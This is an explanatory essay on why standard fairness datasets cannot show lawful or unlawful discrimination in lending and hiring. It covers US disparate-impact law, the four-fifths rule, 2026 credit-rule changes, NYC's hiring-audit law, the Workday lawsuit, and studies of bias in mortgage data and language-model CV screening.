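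Conversations add another difficulty, because applicants choose what to mention and a chatbot can ask different people different questions. Two people with the same finances could give it different information, whereas every row of Adult has the same columns. Small changes in wording can also matter. When Cruz and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of Yi 34B for a number instead of a letter, its accuracy on the same people fell from 72% to 48%.

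## What evidence about lending and hiring requires

To show that a lender or employer treats groups fairly, a researcher needs to know who applied, how the organisation made its decisions, what happened afterwards, what else it could have done, and what the law requires. The standard datasets contain little of this information.

| Evidence needed | Adult | Credit Card Default | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
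| Everyone who applied | No applications | Cardholders only | Approved loans only |
| How the organisation decided | No decisions | Credit limits, but not how the bank set them | Not recorded |
| Outcomes | One year's income, not job performance | Default in one month | Whether the customer paid every instalment |
| Alternatives | No decision to change | Other ways to predict default among existing customers | Other ways to rank approved loans |
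| Facts for a legal test | No employer | Sex and age, but no rejections | Age, but no rejections |

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, such as when a lender rejects a woman it would have approved if she were a man. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that puts one group at a disproportionate disadvantage without a good enough reason.

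The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer's diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. It has since recognised them for age discrimination in employment and for housing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the main US rules on credit discrimination, explains these later rulings in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

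A hiring case about race or sex has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

The four-fifths rule is a rough guide for the first step. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their guidelines on employee selection. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer hires 60 of the men and 21 of the women:

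(21/100) / (60/200) = 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

The ratio is below 0.80, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact. But with so few applicants, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The 0.80 threshold does not account for sampling error, so the guidelines allow exceptions. A ratio below 0.80 may not count as evidence if the numbers are small, and a higher ratio may count if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

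The rule is also lenient when most applicants succeed. A lender that approves 98% of white applicants and 96% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.98, even though it rejects Black applicants twice as often. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment on New York mortgages, a gap of 9.7 percentage points in predicted approvals gave a ratio of 0.88.

The third step requires a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and 4.0% of the approved loans end in default. Without one of its variables, the model would approve 58% and 49%, and 4.1% of the approved loans would default. The ratio of Black to white approval rates would rise from 0.70 to 0.84. A court would then have to decide whether the second model serves the lender's needs well enough, and the law sets no fixed limit on how much extra default a lender must accept.

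This step is the closest thing in law to a fairness benchmark, because both compare the disparity and accuracy of several models. But the legal comparison has to use the lender's own applicants and costs. A method that narrows a disparity on Adult may be worth trying at a bank, but that result does not show that the bank had a workable alternative.

### Why no fairness metric is a legal test

The demographic parity gap corresponds most closely to the first step of a disparate impact case, but it doesn't measure the employer's justification or the available alternatives. It also has to be computed from real selection decisions. In the cleaned Adult data, women are 0.36 times as likely as men to have high incomes. This ratio is far below the four-fifths threshold, but it isn't evidence of disparate impact by an employer because the data record people's incomes rather than whom an employer selected.

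Equal opportunity and calibration are more relevant to the second step. If a credit score predicts repayment well for men and poorly for women, the lender will find it harder to justify using the score. Finding a gap on either metric, or finding none, does not settle whether the lender has a reasonable justification.

Disparate treatment is even harder to infer from any of these metrics. Suppose a lender rejects ten reliable women because they are women, and ten equally reliable men because of clerical errors. If equal numbers of reliable men and women applied, the equal opportunity gap is zero, but the lender has discriminated against ten women. Evidence of disparate treatment has to show why the lender made its decisions, or at least what it would have decided if the applicant's sex had been different.

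### When the adjustment is itself unlawful

Some fairness interventions use a person's group to make the decision, which can itself be disparate treatment. The clearest example is setting a different threshold for each group, which did best in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. Since 1991, US law has prohibited adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that set such thresholds on a hiring test would probably break this rule, even if it did so to reduce a disparity.

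Credit rules are similarly strict. The CFPB allows a statistically sound credit score to use age but no other protected trait, and age cannot count against elderly applicants. That restriction creates a problem for the usual German Credit comparison between customers aged 25 or under and everyone else. Closing the equal opportunity gap might require a lower cut-off for the younger group, which would hold elderly applicants to a stricter standard than people in their early twenties.

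Lenders used to be freer to consider group membership in special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. The CFPB's 2026 rule prohibits for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for programmes they design themselves. In August, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

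Interventions that use the protected attribute only in training, such as reweighing and the reductions approach, are less obviously unlawful because the finished model can treat two people with the same financial records identically. However, the CFPB's rule also covers neutral criteria designed as proxies to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. A rejected man might argue that a model trained to approve more women fits this description, but it is unclear how far that argument would succeed.

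Papers that compare interventions only by accuracy and fairness leave out whether a lender or employer could legally adopt each one. Even the most accurate method for a given fairness gap is no use to an organization that cannot legally adopt it.

### Credit law in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other traits in 1976. For almost fifty years, Regulation B, which implements the Act, allowed disparate impact claims. A CFPB rule published in April 2026 removes the language allowing them and states that the "effects test" does not apply under the Act. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

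The dispute is about how to read the statute. The CFPB argues that laws allowing disparate impact claims refer to the effects of an action, and that this statute refers only to discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits. It also worries that the threat of liability leads lenders to consider race and sex when designing policies. Opponents rely partly on a 1976 Senate report, which said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

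The Supreme Court has never decided the question. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such lawsuit. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

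Other laws still apply. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. The same gap in approval rates could therefore be lawful for a credit card, on the CFPB's reading, but open to challenge for a mortgage.

States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that one of the company's models used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement does not establish that these allegations were true, but the case shows that the evidence involved concerns a particular variable, its effect on real applicants, and whether the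 company could lend without it. Credit Card Default and German Credit could not support a similar case because they leave out everyone the bank rejected.

### Hiring law and the case against Workday

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited each year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The audit must calculate rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. An impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

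According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also require ratios for combinations of these traits, normally calculated from records of the tool's actual use. An audit on Adult would therefore not satisfy the law. Real records make the results more relevant, but the audit does not need to show whether the tool predicts job performance or whether a less discriminatory tool exists.

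When a tool scores applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure can miss bias in the rest of the distribution. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and four women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

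Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency responsible for the law had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right agency.

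Other places have broader rules. Illinois, for example, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

The most closely watched US case about AI hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He alleges that the company's screening tools discriminate by age, race and disability. One tool compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

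In its US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the court let Mobley seek other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. It listed three things they would have to prove:

- a significant disparate impact on older applicants
- the specific practice at issue
- a causal link between the two.

A long run of rejections is weak evidence that Workday's tool rates older applicants lower. If employers rejected 97% of all applications regardless of age, about one in 20 people who applied for 100 jobs would still be rejected every time. A much better test would compare the tool's ratings of similarly qualified applicants above and below 40. Researchers would need Workday's records and information on how employers used the ratings, since employers can switch the tool off or ignore it.

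Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive (2026) that its tools are not trained to use or identify protected traits such as age. This responds to a claim of disparate treatment but does not rule out disparate impact. A tool that is not given applicants' dates of birth could still favour skills that are more common among younger applicants.

The court ruled in March 2026 that federal age discrimination law allows disparate impact claims by job applicants. In June it allowed claims under California law to proceed and treated Workday as potentially liable for its own conduct, not just as a supplier of software, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. By July it had refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the federal age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates. Even if the applicants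 prove a disparity, a company can defend itself against an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

New York's audits would not have answered the question either, because they do not have to cover age.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

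The Act does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap. It requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative of the people the developer intends the system to be used on, and to suit the place and setting of that use. Adult and the Taiwan data would clearly be unsuitable as the main test data for a European lender. German Credit is European, but its loans date from the 1970s.

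The credit category also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Fraud models of the kind tested on the Bank Account Fraud datasets would therefore not count as high-risk under this category.

### What mortgage records can show

The best public data on US lending decisions come from the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). It requires most mortgage lenders to report each application, including those they reject, with the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income, the size of the loan, and the lender's decision. Researchers can therefore calculate approval rates for actual applicants, which they cannot do with any of the standard datasets.

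The public records lack credit scores, however, so a gap in approvals may partly reflect differences in financial risk. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used a confidential version of the records that includes credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which assess loans without using race. Differences in recorded risk explained most of the racial gaps in rejections. Gaps of one to two percentage points remained, which the researchers attributed at least partly to risk factors missing from their data.

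This is good evidence that lenders treating similar applicants differently accounted for only a small part of the overall gap in those years. It does not conflict with a report by New York's attorney general, cited by Rouzer, which found that lenders rejected applicants of colour more often, even after accounting for credit scores, income and loan size. Even a small remaining gap can affect many people.

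Comparing applicants with the same credit score is a sensible way to look for disparate treatment, but it can hide disparate impact. If the complaint is that lenders rely too heavily on the score, adjusting for it removes the disparity at issue. The researcher then has to test whether lenders' use of the score is justified, which requires repayment data.

HMDA records end with the lending decision, so they do not show whether borrowers repaid. Researchers who add repayment records from another source still face the problem of selective labels, because only applicants who received loans have repayment outcomes.

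### How accurate credit scores are

Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked mortgage and credit records in *How Costly Is Noise?* and found that widely used credit scores are less informative about default for historically underserved groups. The main cause was the limited data in the records rather than the design of the scoring model, because short or sparse credit histories contain less information for any model to use.

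In an invented example, two groups each have 500 people with a 4% risk of default and 500 with a 16% risk, and a lender approves anyone with a predicted risk below 8%. The first group has detailed credit histories, so the model can distinguish lower-risk from higher-risk people, and the lender approves the 500 at lower risk. The second group's histories contain so little information that the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, and the lender approves nobody.

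The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the groups are equally likely to repay. But the lender approves 480 of the 900 people who would repay in the first group and none in the second. If the lender lowered its standard for the second group, it would approve more people but still not know which of them were likely to repay. Better information, such as records of rent payments, could help more if it distinguishes those who would repay from those who wouldn't.

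Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would roughly halve the disparity in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups. The estimate comes from an economic model of how lenders and borrowers would respond, so it is less certain than the finding that the scores differ in accuracy. Still, they identified a cause that an experiment on Adult could not reveal, and their result suggests a remedy other than changing the algorithm.

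### Sending matched applications

Researchers studying hiring can avoid unmeasured differences between applicants by sending employers fictitious applications. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 of them for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They randomly gave each application a distinctively Black or distinctively white name, so the two groups of applicants were equally qualified on average.

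Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with Black names. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had similar contact rates on average, although some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

This is much stronger evidence of unequal treatment than a gap in Adult, because random assignment rules out differences in qualifications. Yet the gap would pass the four-fifths rule. About a quarter of the applications with white names led to a contact, so the ratio of contact rates was roughly 0.92.

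The experiment measured only the first reply, not job offers or pay, and it covered entry-level jobs at large companies. Names can suggest social class as well as race. Because the researchers observed only whether an employer replied, they could not tell whether a recruiter or software had made the decision.

### Testing AI screening tools

Researchers can use the same method on AI models, at far lower cost. Two studies show how much the results depend on the set-up.

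In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put different names on more than 500 real CVs and used three language models to rank the CVs by how closely they matched job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues asked chatbots to score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models generally gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

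Black men were at a disadvantage in both studies, but the gender results were opposite. The studies used different models and tasks, one ranking documents by similarity and the other giving scores, so neither result is a general fact about AI in hiring. Newer models may also behave differently. An employer would need to test the tool it uses with its own job descriptions and instructions, and check how recruiters act on the results.

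### Restricted access and missing data

The strongest evidence is often the hardest to get, because lenders and software companies hold the records that would show how their models treat applicants. Outsiders usually see those records only through a lawsuit, an investigation or a research agreement. Studies that depend on a company's cooperation may also over-represent careful companies.

Information about protected traits is often missing as well. US lenders generally cannot ask applicants for non-mortgage credit about their race or sex, and some mortgage applicants choose not to answer. Researchers often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which can distort the measured gap in approval rates. Suppose two groups are the same size and the method assigns 20% of each to the other group, with errors unrelated to the lender's decisions. A real gap of 10 percentage points would appear as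 6. Some commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may lawfully use such estimates to check their own compliance.

Each source also covers only part of lending or hiring. HMDA covers mortgages but not credit cards, and the experiment with invented applicants covers first contacts but not promotions. New York City's law requires audits only of automated tools that an employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other criterion, or uses to override other conclusions, so a tool with less influence may never be audited.

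### Checking audit code on a public dataset

Public datasets are still useful for testing audit software. A company usually cannot share its applicants' records with outside programmers, but anyone can run the software on Adult and compare the results with known answers.

A programmer can use the cleaned Adult dataset to test software that calculates impact ratios. It has 1,669 high earners among 14,695 women and 9,539 among 30,527 men. If the programmer treats the income label as a hiring decision, the impact ratio for women should be 0.36. Changing 300 women's labels from high to low income should reduce it to 0.30. If the software gives a different number, it may have reversed the favourable label, dropped incomplete groups or divided by the wrong total.

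A programmer can use the same data to test whether an audit by race and sex warns users about Adult's smallest groups. The programmer can also create scores that put equal shares of men and women above the median but very different shares in the top tenth, then check whether the audit detects the difference. These tests can find mistakes in the code before an auditor uses it on real applicants.
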